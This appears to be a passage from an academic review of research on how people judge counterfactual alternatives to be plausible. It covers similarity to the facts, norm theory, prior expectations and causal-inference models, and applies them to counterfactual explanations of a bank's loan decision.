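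### Changing how similar an alternative seems

Correlations between similarity and plausibility ratings don't show whether one affects the other. People may have found alternatives plausible because they seemed similar to the memory, or they may have rated them as similar because they already found them plausible. Both ratings may also have depended on something else, such as how common the imagined event is. For example, jumping over a backpack is similar to tripping over it, but it is also an ordinary thing to do, so either fact could explain why it seems plausible.

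De Brigard and colleagues addressed part of this problem in seven studies with 6,405 people. They again found that perceived similarity to the actual world predicted plausibility. People who attended to the differences between the imagined world and the actual one saw the two as less similar and tended to judge the counterfactual less plausible. Attending to what was identical had the opposite effect on both judgements.

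This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the imagined event itself doesn't change. Thinking about the differences doesn't make such events any rarer, so if plausibility depended only on how common they are, there would be no reason to expect the judgement to change. The shift in attention also comes before the judgement, so it is hard to argue that plausibility was affecting similarity instead.

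Attention might still affect plausibility by some other route. Someone who thinks about how a world where they caught their flight would differ from the actual one may notice that the traffic would have had to be lighter. That difference is also an obstacle, so noticing it could make catching the flight seem less plausible even if overall similarity played no part. So I think perceived similarity probably plays a causal role, though the studies don't completely isolate its effect.

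The correlation, at least, seems fairly general. Later research has found it for counterfactuals about general knowledge as well as personal memories, and it was stronger in older adults than in younger ones.

Algorithms that measure similarity with a fixed distance do not capture the effect of attention. In the loan example, (31.2, 4.4) is 2.68 from the factual input however the bank presents it. In its letter, the bank could emphasize the missing 1,200 euros of income and 2,400 euros of savings, or how much of the application could have stayed the same. If the findings carry over to explanations of software, the second emphasis would make the counterfactual more believable.

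### Which alternatives come to mind first

People usually have to come up with alternatives to what happened before they can judge them. *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2025) gives the example of someone who got lost in a forest. That person could imagine having brought a map, having asked another hiker for directions, or even Bigfoot leading them back to the path. The researchers expected people to produce the more plausible alternatives first.

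In the first experiment, 136 people recalled one event from their lives and then imagined four different versions of it, with 12 seconds for each. They didn't know they would have to imagine more than one. After each version, they rated its plausibility, vividness and difficulty on five-point scales. Plausibility fell by an average of 0.08 points with each new version, and vividness by 0.07. In a second experiment with 332 people, the fourth version was rated 0.38 points less plausible and 0.26 points less vivid than the first. These results were adjusted for how often people had thought about each version before, so familiarity probably doesn't explain them.

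Difficulty didn't change significantly in either experiment, which is the researchers' main evidence against the old idea that people judge plausibility by ease of imagining. But it rose slightly in both, by 0.06 points per version in the first and by 0.13 between the first and fourth versions in the second. A safer conclusion is that difficulty changed less than plausibility did. The second experiment in the later paper by Morales-Torres and colleagues probably reports the same data, since its 468 participants exactly match the combined samples of 136 and 332, so the paper adds less independent evidence than it seems to. In its third experiment, with 77 people, the most plausible and vivid versions again came first.

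These experiments support the similarity hypothesis only indirectly. Nobody rated how similar the versions were to the memory, so some versions may have come to mind early and seemed plausible because they were likely in general rather than because they were close to what happened. The plausibility scale in the 2025 experiments also ran from "not likely" to "very likely", which may have led people to think about probability.

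### Close but improbable

Hájek (2025) argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers should abandon similarity altogether, partly because it can conflict with probability. Suppose you arrive a minute early for an appointment after a long journey. Getting lost very briefly would have differed least from what happened, and you would still have been on time. A theory based on intuitive similarity therefore implies that if you had got lost, you would have arrived on time. But perhaps you were most likely to get lost by missing a turn-off, which would have meant a long delay. The theory ignores this possibility because a less probable way of getting lost is closer to what happened.

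Hájek also argues against Lewis using Lewis's own example, which supposes that Lewis is over 7 feet tall. Lewis had assumed that, other things being equal, worlds are closer when his height in them is closer to his actual height. If the supposition is instead that he is at least 7 feet tall, the same ordering implies that he would be exactly 7 feet tall, to infinitely many decimal places. Hájek finds this absurdly specific, because nothing in the supposition favours that height over slightly greater ones.

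The closest counterfactual in the loan example has the same feature. Ordering by distance makes it true that the score would have been exactly 40 if the bank had approved the application, although most approved customers presumably score more. In a counterfactual explanation, we suppose that the applicant had the figures (31.2, 4.4) and use the bank's rule to determine what the bank would then have done, so the explanation doesn't depend on that claim about the score. Hájek's objection applies only when we suppose the approval and ask what the applicant's figures would have been.

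Hájek thinks of counterfactuals as hypothetical predictions. "If the cup had been released, it would have fallen" is a prediction about what would have followed, made from a time when someone could have released the cup. Nobody thinks an ordinary prediction is true because the future it describes resembles the present, so it is unclear why similarity should matter for hypothetical ones. Hájek proposes that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if and only if the chance of C given A was 1 shortly before A would have happened.

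On this view, the sentence about the cup is strictly false, because there is always some chance that an updraught would have caught the cup. Hájek accepts this and says that such sentences are often approximately true, because the chance of the stated outcome is close to 1. Other philosophers require only a very high chance for such a sentence to be true.

Hájek's theory and computational plausibility both rely on probability, but of different kinds. A density constraint measures how common a set of figures is among approved borrowers, whereas the chances in Hájek's theory concern a particular case at a particular time. An applicant with an income of 30 may have had almost no chance of reaching 80, even if 80 is the most common income among approved borrowers.

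Much of this criticism affects only theories of truth. Someone who finds a height of 7 feet more believable than one of 7 feet 3 inches doesn't have to accept that Lewis would have been exactly 7 feet tall, because plausibility comes in degrees and a high rating for one alternative doesn't exclude the others. The same applies to Hájek's example "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Under a similarity theory, this is true if Rome is the closer possibility, but Hájek and most people he has asked think it is false. A psychologist can still accept that Rome is the more believable destination without accepting any claim about where we would be.

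The conflict between similarity and probability matters for psychological plausibility. If believability depended only on similarity, people should find it more plausible that they got briefly lost and arrived on time than that they missed the turn-off and arrived late. That prediction may well be wrong. The correlations Stanley and colleagues found can't test it, because the alternatives people imagine for their own lives are often both close to what happened and fairly likely. People might also combine similarity and probability, as some recent models assume.

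### Which similarity?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more basic complaint in a 1970 essay that Hájek quotes, calling similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two worlds are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so a theory based on similarity predicts nothing until we specify which respects count. Otherwise, we could claim that whichever counterfactual people accept describes the most similar world.

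Lewis offers a partial reply in the 1973 paper. He concedes that similarity is imprecise, but points out that counterfactuals are too, and thinks the two kinds of imprecision go together. People can also compare complicated things such as cities and philosophies without first agreeing on criteria, because they have a fair idea of what others will consider important.

That reply did not resolve an example from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose it is true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. A world where Nixon presses the button but the signal fails to arrive is much more similar to ours than a world with a holocaust, so the theory seems to imply that there would have been no holocaust.

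Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, responds by specifying which similarities matter. He imagines a world with deterministic laws and a button in perfect working order, and compares several ways in which Nixon could have pressed it:

- A tiny "miracle", meaning a violation of the actual laws of nature, makes a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. He presses the button, and the holocaust follows.
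- There is no miracle, so under deterministic laws the whole past has to differ from the actual past.
- A second tiny miracle stops the signal. Life goes on much as before, but there are fingerprints on the button and Nixon has drunk more gin.
- A vast miracle stops the signal and removes every trace, down to the light waves that left through the window.

Fine's sentence is true only if the first world counts as the closest. Lewis therefore gives first priority to avoiding large and varied miracles, which rules out the last world. His second priority is to maximise the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly, which rules out the world with a different past. His third is to avoid small miracles. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing, so the world where the signal fails gains almost nothing from resembling ours so closely, and its second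 miracle counts against it.

Hájek replies that these weights produce new absurdities. A tritium atom, which is radioactive, did not decay last year. On Lewis's weights, if it had decayed, it would have done so in the year's final second, because the later the decay, the longer the world matches ours perfectly. But that is the least probable second, since the probability of decay falls steadily over the year. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so the last second is only about 5% less probable than the first, but there is still no good reason to single it out.

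Lewis's weights give little support to the psychological hypothesis. Lewis chose them to give the right truth values, and recommends using what we know about counterfactuals to find the right similarity relation, "not the other way around". That is a reasonable way to build a theory of truth, but a psychologist who inferred similarity from people's plausibility judgements and then used it to explain those judgements would be arguing in a circle.

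Lewis also warns that the similarity relation that governs counterfactuals is not the one people use when asked how similar two things are. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, the world would be very different, and also true that if he had pressed it and the signal had failed, the world would not be very different. If everyday similarity governed the first sentence, the closest worlds where Nixon pressed the button would be ones where the signal failed, and the sentence would be false. Stanley and colleagues' participants were using everyday similarity when they rated their memories, so their results are not evidence for or against Lewis's semantics, and Lewis's reply to Fine doesn't protect the psychological hypothesis from cases in which everyday similarity and probability conflict.

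Goodman's complaint also applies to the psychology, but the experiments partly answer it. People rated similarity and plausibility separately, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. But the ratings don't show which respects of similarity people had in mind. The effects of attention suggest that these shift easily, so a distance measure that fits a person's judgements on one occasion may not fit them on another.

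The ratings also can't separate closeness to what happened from closeness to what people expected, because many better alternatives presumably restore the normal course of events. People don't usually trip over a backpack when they walk into a lecture hall, so a version in which the student gets past it is close both to what happened and to what the student would have expected.

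## Plausibility as fit with what a person expects

A researcher can separate closeness to what happened from closeness to what people expected only in a case where something unusual happened. Replacing the unusual event with the usual one then moves the story away from the facts and towards the expectation. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) wrote such a story, about a fatal car accident, in *The Simulation Heuristic*.

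### Undoing an accident

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people use a shortcut, the simulation heuristic, to answer many questions about what could happen or could have happened. People run something like a mental simulation: they set the starting conditions, let the situation play out, and judge an outcome by how easily the simulation reaches it. To imagine a different past, they first have to change something, and the story tested what they would change.

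A truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits Mr Jones's car at a junction and kills him. In one version, he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early to do some chores. Students completed the sentence "If only..." as his family and friends might have done. The table counts the first change each student mentioned. (The columns add up to 65 and 62, slightly more than the stated group sizes of 62 and 61.)

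| What the student changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 33 | 8 |
| Time of leaving work | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Of the 59 students who changed the route or the time, 49 (83%) replaced the unusual value with the usual one. Kahneman and Tversky call this a downhill change, as opposed to an uphill change, which introduces something unlikely. They took the terms from cross-country skiing, where the run down from a peak is much easier than the climb back. They conclude that an exception is psychologically closer to the norm than the norm is to the exception. An ordinary distance measure can't reproduce this, because it gives the same distance in both directions.

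No student wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, though that is about the smallest change that would have saved him. Kahneman and Tversky infer that people don't mentally undo events by making arbitrary changes to continuous quantities. But the closest counterfactual in the loan example makes exactly this kind of change.

But normality doesn't explain all the answers. Across the two versions, 33 students had Mr Jones drive through the amber light, although the story says that he often braked in such situations. Only 31 removed the teenager, whose behaviour was the strangest thing in the story. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people mainly change whatever they are focusing on, and they tested this with a version that said more about the teenager. When students answered as the teenager's relatives, 68% removed him, compared with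 28% of those who answered as Mr Jones's relatives.

Their story about the two missed flights is evidence against using prior expectations as the reference point. Both travellers arrive 30 minutes late and expect to have missed their flights, but one flight was delayed and left only five minutes earlier. Of the students asked, 96% thought that the traveller who missed the delayed flight would be more upset. A difference in expectations can't explain this, but he did come closer to catching his flight.

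### Norms that come after the event

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, offer a way to account for both stories. They argue that people often judge an event against a norm that they construct after it happens. The norm consists of the similar past events and imagined variants that the event brings to mind. An event seems abnormal if alternatives to it come to mind easily. The traveller who was five minutes late can easily imagine catching the plane, so missing it seems abnormal, even though he expected to miss it.

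The theory gives each value of a feature a normality between 0 and 1, which is its availability (how readily it comes to mind) divided by the availability of the most available value. If savings of 5 come most readily to a loan applicant's mind and savings of 2 come half as readily, then 5 has a normality of 1 and 2 has a normality of 0.5. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1, so one value can become more normal without making another less normal. Normality also differs from probability when values cover ranges of different widths. A man is more likely to be 5 feet 10 inches tall to the nearest inch than 175 centimetres tall to the nearest centimetre, because an inch covers a wider range, but neither height is more normal.

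In another of Kahneman and Miller's examples, a diner winces after tasting the soup. If a second diner then tastes the same soup and stifles a cry, an onlooker won't be surprised, even if they hadn't predicted it. The second reaction reminds the onlooker of the first, which helps create the norm that makes the second seem normal. A bank's explanation could work the same way, by reminding the applicant of a friend who got a loan after saving more. If so, asking applicants beforehand what they expect would miss part of what they compare the explanation with.

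Kahneman and Miller also connect norms to Lewis's closeness between worlds. They suggest that an alternative seems close if people can reach it by changing features they readily change. On this view, what is normal affects how close an alternative seems, so normality and closeness to the facts are not really competing criteria. But the theory makes predictions only if researchers can say in advance which features people will change.

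People also change features that are not exceptional. In a card game, people who had to reverse the result by changing one card usually strengthened the losing hand, even though weakening the winning hand would often have removed something rarer. In another study, people saw the body weights and best lifts of ten weightlifters, with the last entry out of line. When asked to make the surprising entry fit their expectations, 86% of those who changed only one number changed the lift. Kahneman and Miller take this as evidence that people change effects more readily than causes. A counterfactual explanation does the opposite, since it changes the applicant's figures to get a different decision. Someone surprised by a refusal may find it more natural to imagine the bank deciding differently.

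Much of the other evidence concerns regret. Kahneman and Miller asked 138 people about two men who each picked up a hitch-hiker and were robbed. Most respondents (88%) expected the man who almost never picked up hitch-hikers to feel more regret than the one who often did. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports replicating this kind of effect in two pre-registered studies with 684 participants in total.

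How normal an event seems can also affect people's judgments when its perceived probability stays the same. In a study by Miller and McFarland, people recommended over $100,000 more compensation for a man injured in a robbery if he was in an unfamiliar shop because his regular one was closed. They judged the probability of being shot to be equally low in both shops.

None of these studies measured how believable the alternatives were. The accident story gives some indirect support, because Morales-Torres and colleagues found that people tend to think of their more plausible alternatives first. But the story may be a poor guide to how people react to decisions about themselves. De Brigard describes research in which readers of a story mostly imagined changing actions the character could control, while people who had made the decision themselves focused on circumstances they couldn't control.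 A rejected applicant is in the latter position.

### Scoring fit with prior knowledge

The Plausibility Analysis Model is a computer program that rates how plausible short scenarios are. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, based it on the idea that a scenario is plausible if it fits what people already know. The fit is good if many pieces of knowledge support the scenario, the explanation is simple, and nobody has to invent anything to make it work.

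The program takes two sentences, such as "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled." It first simplifies the words, for example by replacing "hounds" with "dog", and turns the sentences into statements such as growl(dog). It then searches a store of general knowledge for conditions under which a dog might growl. Each way of meeting the conditions is a path. On one path, the dogs growl at the fox because they are hunting it, which is possible because dogs are predators and foxes are prey. On another, the dogs are in pain. On a third, they growl at some other creature, which makes the path hypothetical because the sentences don't mention one.

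The program uses the number of paths P, their average number of conditions L, and the proportion that are hypothetical H. Connell and Keane (2005), in *Broadening Plausibility*, give the rating as

10 × (1 − (1 − 1/(L + 1)) / (P + 1 − H))²

The rating rises with the number of paths and falls as the paths get longer or more hypothetical. For "The waitress dropped the cup. The cup was delicate", the program finds one path with one condition and nothing hypothetical. The fraction is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the rating is 10 × 0.75² ≈ 5.6. If the cup glistened instead, the program finds two paths, both hypothetical, with an average of three conditions. The fraction is 0.75/2 = 0.375, so the rating is about 3.9. The 2006 version replaces H with the number of non-hypothetical paths but gives the same ratings for these two examples.

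| After the waitress dropped the cup, it... | Paths | Average length | Non-hypothetical paths | Program's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smashed | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| was delicate | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| glistened | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| floated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Connell and Keane compared the program's ratings of 60 sentence pairs with people's average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation was 0.776, so the program's ratings accounted for about 60% of the variance in people's. Both sets of ratings were highest for pairs in which one event caused the other (8.3 for the program and 7.8 for people). Pairs in which the second sentence described something came next (6.1 and 5.5), then pairs in which one event merely followed another (5.5 and 4.2), and finally unrelated pairs (1.5 and 2.0).

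The researchers wrote the knowledge entries without consulting the test sentences, so they didn't simply build in the answers. The order of the four types also stayed the same when they varied the weight of each quantity between roughly 50% and 150% of its normal value. But the published statistics imply that differences between the four types account for about 86% of the variance in the program's ratings. The correlation is therefore mainly evidence that the program ranks the types correctly, and weaker evidence that it can tell a very plausible causal pair from a slightly less plausible one.

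The human ratings came from experiments by Connell and Keane (2004), who also varied how the words in each pair tend to occur together in ordinary text. The type of connection between the events affected plausibility, but word co-occurrence had no reliable effect, so familiar word combinations don't seem to be enough to make a pair plausible.

Participants rated these scenarios without hearing what had really happened, so the scenarios were not counterfactuals, and resemblance to an actual event can't explain the ratings. But the program doesn't quite compute similarity to an expected event. It gives a smashed cup a high rating because there are many ways to explain it, without measuring how similar it is to a typical cup.

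A loan applicant who thinks that savings are irrelevant may find it hard to believe that more savings would have got her the loan, because she can't see how one leads to the other. *Making the Implausible Plausible* (Connell, 2004) found in two experiments that people judged implausible scenarios more plausible when they were encouraged to connect the events. So the bank might make its explanation more believable by adding that savings help borrowers through months when they earn less. This addition would not bring the counterfactual any closer to the facts or to what the applicant originally expected.

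### Explaining a surprising output

Research on explanations of software has mostly studied a different expectation, the output the user thought the software would give. In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that mention this expectation before correcting it. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions about the input, and a basic explanation lists the answers that led to it.

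In one case, a decision tree allocates nursery places. One child already has good childcare. In the data, 54% of such children go on the waiting list and only 11% get priority, but the tree gives this child priority. The longer explanation is that, although one might expect the waiting list, children with good childcare are almost certain to get priority if their parents have challenging jobs and their health is average.

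Maruf and colleagues analysed responses from 83 people, of whom 41 judged nursery cases and 42 judged whether customers would leave a telephone company. Participants saw how common each outcome was overall and for each feature value, and guessed the outcome. They then saw the prediction with a basic explanation and a longer one side by side. They preferred the longer explanation 112 times and the basic one 45 times in the nursery cases, and 117 and 78 times in the telephone cases. In the remaining comparisons, they liked both or neither.

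The next table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with the longer explanation's rating first in each cell. Participants who couldn't decide on a guess count as not having predicted the outcome.

| Rating | Guess matched the prediction | Guess did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Nursery: helps me understand the reasoning | 3.61 / 3.20 | 3.61 / 2.66 |
| Nursery: makes me willing to act | 3.64 / 3.41 | 3.40 / 2.87 |
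| Telephone: helps me understand the reasoning | 3.45 / 3.35 | 3.62 / 3.25 |
| Telephone: makes me willing to act | 3.14 / 3.17 | 3.25 / 2.83 |

All the differences in the nursery cases were statistically significant, but only the last one in the telephone cases was. In the nursery cases, the longer explanation got the same score for understanding whether or not the prediction surprised people. The gap between the two explanations widened because people found the basic one less helpful when they were surprised.

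The longer explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29. This difference may explain some of the preference for the longer ones, but probably not all of it. In a telephone case where the outcome was as expected and the longer explanation covered only a feature that surprisingly had no effect, participants preferred the basic explanation by 20 to 14.

Another limitation is that Maruf and colleagues computed the expectations from the data and gave participants the same statistics. They explicitly don't claim to have addressed users' actual expectations. Outside the laboratory, people have their own beliefs, which may not match the data.

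In a second experiment, 89 people played the role of patients and chose follow-up questions after a decision tree predicted their risk of heart disease. When their goal was to understand or change the prediction, the top-ranked question was which changes would lead to a different prediction. So people do seem to want counterfactuals. But participants' guesses disagreed with the tree in only 13% of cases, too few for the researchers to analyse the effect of surprise.

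Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked what kind of explanation people want. Participants read scenarios about a program that classifies text. One group chose explanations from a list, and the other described what they wanted in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and those who did want one tended to prefer a factual explanation (what led to the output). After an unexpected output, preferences shifted towards mechanistic explanations (how the system works), although the answers also depended on whether people chose from a list. A counterfactual explanation may therefore leave out what some surprised users most want to know.

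These results fit a pattern in ordinary conversation. As *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021) points out, people who explain an event often address something that didn't happen but that the listener might have expected. A counterfactual explanation can do this if the program has information about which output the user expected. When there are only two possible outputs, the explanation can only address the other one. In the nursery example, the tree can give a child priority, put the child on the waiting list or reject the child. If a parent expected a rejection, explaining how a child on the waiting list could have got priority won't help.

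### Expectations compared with the facts

The claim that psychological plausibility is similarity to the user's expectations has only partial support. Maruf and colleagues studied expected outputs, as did Riveiro and Thill, but the claim is about the altered input. Connell and Keane measured plausibility directly, but for scenarios that had no factual case to compare them with. None of these studies varied a counterfactual's distance from what people expected while keeping its distance from the facts fixed.

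The two kinds of similarity should usually agree when the facts are ordinary, but they can disagree in unusual cases. Suppose the loan applicant normally has savings of 5, but has just paid for a new boiler and applies with savings of 2. With her usual savings, (30, 5), she would have scored 40 and got the loan. The closest counterfactual, (31.2, 4.4), is slightly nearer to the factual input, at a distance of 2.68 rather than 3, but it is 1.34 away from her normal situation, (30, 5). If people judge by what is normal, she should find it easier to believe that she could have had her usual savings than that she could have had the values in the closest counterfactual.

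Another applicant might have the same figures but have never had savings above 2, so savings of 5 would be an exception for him. A program that uses only the factual input has to rank the alternatives identically for both applicants, although norm theory predicts that they will find different alternatives believable.

The missed flights show that prior expectations alone don't explain believability. A norm that people form after the event may explain the rest, but it is harder to measure than a belief they can report in advance. A more cautious hypothesis is that believability depends on the prior expectation, the later norm, and whether people can see how the alternative would have happened.

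### When the expectation is false

Fitting an explanation to someone's expectations is risky if those expectations are wrong. The applicant who believes that only income counts expects to hear that an income of 36 would have been enough. A program that looked for the approved input nearest to her expectation would choose exactly that, (36, 2). The explanation is true, and she would probably believe it, but it would also seem to confirm that savings don't matter. She might then spend years trying to earn another 6,000 euros when 3,000 euros of extra savings would have been enough.

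She couldn't discover the mistake by testing the explanation, because the bank really would approve her with an income of 36. The closest counterfactual would at least have given her a hint that savings matter, though she might have dismissed it.

A false belief is less dangerous when it also leads to a wrong prediction. If she had thought that an income of 33 would be enough, a truthful explanation couldn't confirm this, because (33, 2) scores only 37. The approved input nearest to that expectation is (33.6, 3.2), which includes more savings and so gives her a hint that savings matter. The danger is greatest when a person predicts the right decision for the wrong reason, because the explanation then doesn't have to contradict the false belief.

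A program could instead correct the expectation, as Maruf and colleagues did. The bank might write, "You may think that only income matters, but with your current income, another 3,000 euros of savings would have been enough." This would still be a counterfactual explanation, but it would also tell her where her belief was wrong. The ratings from the nursery cases suggest that people can welcome such a correction when a decision surprises them. But Maruf and colleagues asked participants whether they felt they understood the reasoning, and someone with a false belief can feel that too. A better test would ask participants to predict the bank's decisions for new applicants who differ only in their savings.

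## An experiment that combines closeness with prior probability

John usually takes between 20 and 30 minutes to drive to work, but today he took 40. If he had taken less than 40 minutes, how long would he have taken? An answer of 25 minutes would be typical for him, and 39 would be close to what happened. Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues (2023) use this question in *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* to introduce the hypothesis that people compromise between the two. On this view, an alternative is more plausible if it is closer to what happened, and also if it has a higher prior probability, which is how likely it is in general, before one learns what happened.

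The actual 40 minutes might influence people's answers for at least two reasons. People might find 39 plausible because it is close to 40. Or they might infer from the long drive that traffic was heavy, and keep most of that traffic when they imagine the drive going differently, so that the imagined drive is also longer than usual. Both explanations predict an answer between 25 and 40. To tell them apart, Quillien and colleagues needed a case in which inferring the cause would lead people to favour alternatives far from what happened.

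### Keeping some causes and redrawing others

The idea that people keep the traffic comes from a model by Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*. In their main example, cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm, which disturbs the neighbours. Whether the smoke reaches the alarm also depends on air currents that nobody observes. The model treats such hidden factors as background causes with their own prior probabilities, and generates alternatives in three steps:

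1. Infer the state of each background cause from what happened.
2. Keep each inferred state with probability s, and otherwise draw a new state from the prior.
3. Work out what follows from these states, and discard any result that contradicts the supposition, such as a drive of 40 minutes or more.

The second step, written as a formula, is

P(U′ | U) = s · δ(U) + (1 − s) · P(U′)

where U is a cause's actual state, U′ is its state in the alternative, and δ(U) puts all the probability on the actual state. Suppose a cause is present half the time, and the evidence makes someone 90% sure that it was present today. With s = 0.64, the probability that it is present in the alternative is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.756. If s is 0, the person ignores what happened today. If s is 1, every background cause stays as it was, as in an earlier model by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

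Lucas and Kemp also suggest why people might reason this way. In their account, another world split off from ours some time ago, and the background causes have since been changing at random in both worlds, without any change in how common they are in the long run. Then s = e^(−2l), where l is the time since the split. The two worlds share nearly all their background causes just after the split, but the overlap shrinks over time until they share them only by chance. Lucas and Kemp concede that this doesn't suit Lewis's example of kangaroos without tails, because that supposition isn't about any particular time.

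They tested the model on 64 people, who read about hormones in laboratory mice. In one experiment, two unrelated hormones were each present in about 10% of mice, and one mouse had both. Participants judged whether this mouse would still have had the second hormone if the first had been absent. The probability should be 0.1 for someone who ignored the actual mouse, and 1 for someone who changed as little about it as possible. With s = 0.53, the value that best fitted all six experiments, the model predicts 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.1 = 0.577. The average answer was 0.53 when participants imagined observing that the first hormone was absent, and 0.72 when they imagined that a special diet had prevented it.

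These intermediate answers are weaker evidence for a compromise than they seem. Other participants, who didn't know that the mouse had either hormone, should have answered about 0.1, but they averaged 0.41 and 0.46. People answered yes or no and rated their confidence. Lucas and Kemp converted "not at all confident" into a probability of 0.5, so uncertainty alone could push the averages towards 0.5. The difference between the two groups is better evidence that the actual mouse influenced people's answers.

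Another experiment bears more directly on closest counterfactuals. Two hormones were each present in about 90% of mice, and either was enough to cause a third. A particular mouse had none of the three. The smallest change that would have produced the third hormone was to add just one of the other two, which would give each a probability of 0.5. But people judged each of them more likely to be present than absent. In the model, each starts with a probability of 0.47 × 0.9 = 0.423. Supposing that the third hormone is present rules out the cases where both are absent, which raises each probability to about 0.63. So people were apparently willing to imagine both changes when both were likely in general, even though one would have been enough.

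Across the six experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with people's average answers. The correlation was 0.21 for Pearl's model and 0.66 for a model that ignores what happened. The best mixture of those two reached only 0.83, so the results don't seem to come from some people always keeping the actual state while others always ignore it.

### The berry experiment

Quillien and colleagues asked people to imagine studying an animal on another planet. Participants in the main condition learned that an enzyme makes the animal eat either very few or very many berries, and that without the enzyme it eats a moderate number. They then saw records for 40 days, which showed whether the animal had the enzyme and how many berries it ate, from 1 to 10. The animal had the enzyme on half the days.

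Participants next considered days on which the animal ate 1, 5, 6 or 10 berries and nobody had tested it for the enzyme. They judged, for example, how many berries it would have eaten if it had eaten more than 1. For each possible number, they set a slider to show how strongly they agreed that the animal would have eaten that many.

An example with invented numbers shows why large amounts should become plausible again after the animal eats one berry. Suppose that with the enzyme it eats few berries on 45% of days, a moderate number on 10% and many on 45%, and that without the enzyme these figures are 5%, 90% and 5%. If it ate few berries today, the probability that it had the enzyme is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. By the calculation above, the enzyme is then present in 75.6% of the alternatives. The probability of many berries is 0.756 × 0.45 + 0.244 × 0.05 = 0.352, and the probability of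 a moderate number is 0.756 × 0.1 + 0.244 × 0.9 = 0.295. The table gives these as shares of the alternatives in which the animal eats a moderate number or many, along with the results for two other values of s.

| How the model treats the enzyme | Moderate number | Many |
|---|---|---|
| Always redraws it (s = 0) | 67% | 33% |
| Usually keeps it (s = 0.64) | 46% | 54% |
| Always keeps it (s = 1) | 31% | 69% |

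A moderate number of berries is closer to what the animal ate and twice as common overall, so neither numerical closeness nor overall frequency favours many berries. The model favours many berries only because it infers that the animal had the enzyme and usually keeps it.

In one control condition, participants saw the same pattern in the records but learned that eating affects the enzyme, instead of the other way round. In the other, the enzyme and the berries were unrelated. The model then does not use the enzyme when it generates the number of berries, so numbers close to the actual one should simply become more likely.

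Quillien and colleagues recruited 294 people. They excluded 26 who misunderstood the direction of causation and 61 who hadn't learned the frequencies well enough, which left 207. In the main condition, people favoured extreme numbers after the animal ate 1 or 10 berries, and moderate numbers after it ate 5 or 6. This pattern was weak or absent in the two control conditions, which differed significantly from the main condition but not from each other. Since the first control group saw the same relationship between berries and enzyme as the main group, the difference must come from what people believed about the cause.

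People also generally found a number more plausible if it was close to the number the animal had actually eaten, but this effect wasn't statistically significant in the condition where eating affected the enzyme.

### How well the model fits

The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the 84 average ratings. Quillien and colleagues fitted two values of s: 0.64 for the enzyme and 0.09 for all the other background factors that affect how much the animal eats. The second value means that the model moves these other factors about 91% of the way back to their average. So people mostly kept the enzyme, the one cause they knew about, and kept very little of the other factors behind the exact number of berries.

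They compared this model with simpler versions, including one that used only the prior and one that used only the inferred actual state. Others always kept one kind of cause and always redrew the other, or didn't infer the enzyme from the berries. The full model fitted much better than all of these, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and the evidence favoured it by a factor of more than 10,000 in every comparison.

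Quillien and colleagues mention two limits. The model describes average judgements, and they doubt that any individual works out a full distribution over the alternatives. People may instead imagine a few cases and extrapolate, and individual answers did vary. They also had to make assumptions about how participants represented the causes, particularly those nobody had described to them.

The ratings are also an indirect measure of psychological plausibility. Participants said how many berries the animal *would* have eaten under a supposition, which is a little different from how believable they found it that the animal could have eaten that many. And because the researchers rescaled each set of ratings to add up to 1, the results show which alternatives people favoured, but not whether they found any of them very believable. The experiment is still relevant to the conflict Hájek described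 between similarity and probability, and people in it didn't simply choose the numerically closest alternative.

### Further tests

The same compromise may affect which events people call causes. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, describe a game in which Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. Only one ball in ten in the first box is coloured, but she draws a coloured one and wins. If s is 0.5, when people imagine other ways the round could have gone, she will draw a coloured ball from the first box in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of them. Quillien and Lucas propose that people see the draw as a cause of the win if the two are strongly correlated across these imagined rounds.

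When they reanalysed data from nine earlier studies, a version that ignored what had actually happened still fitted reasonably well, so those studies couldn't show that closeness matters. They designed their own experiments to separate the two versions, and the results favoured a compromise, with s = 0.73.

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, asked 47 students for 56 judgements each about hormones in mice, which was enough to fit the model to each person separately. The median s was only 0.264, and s varied widely between students. A model that ignored the actual mouse best described 21% of them. Predicted and observed counterfactual judgements correlated at about 0.95 for the group's averages, but at an average of only 0.64 for individuals. A program that used the group's value of s to choose explanations could therefore do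 badly for many of its users.

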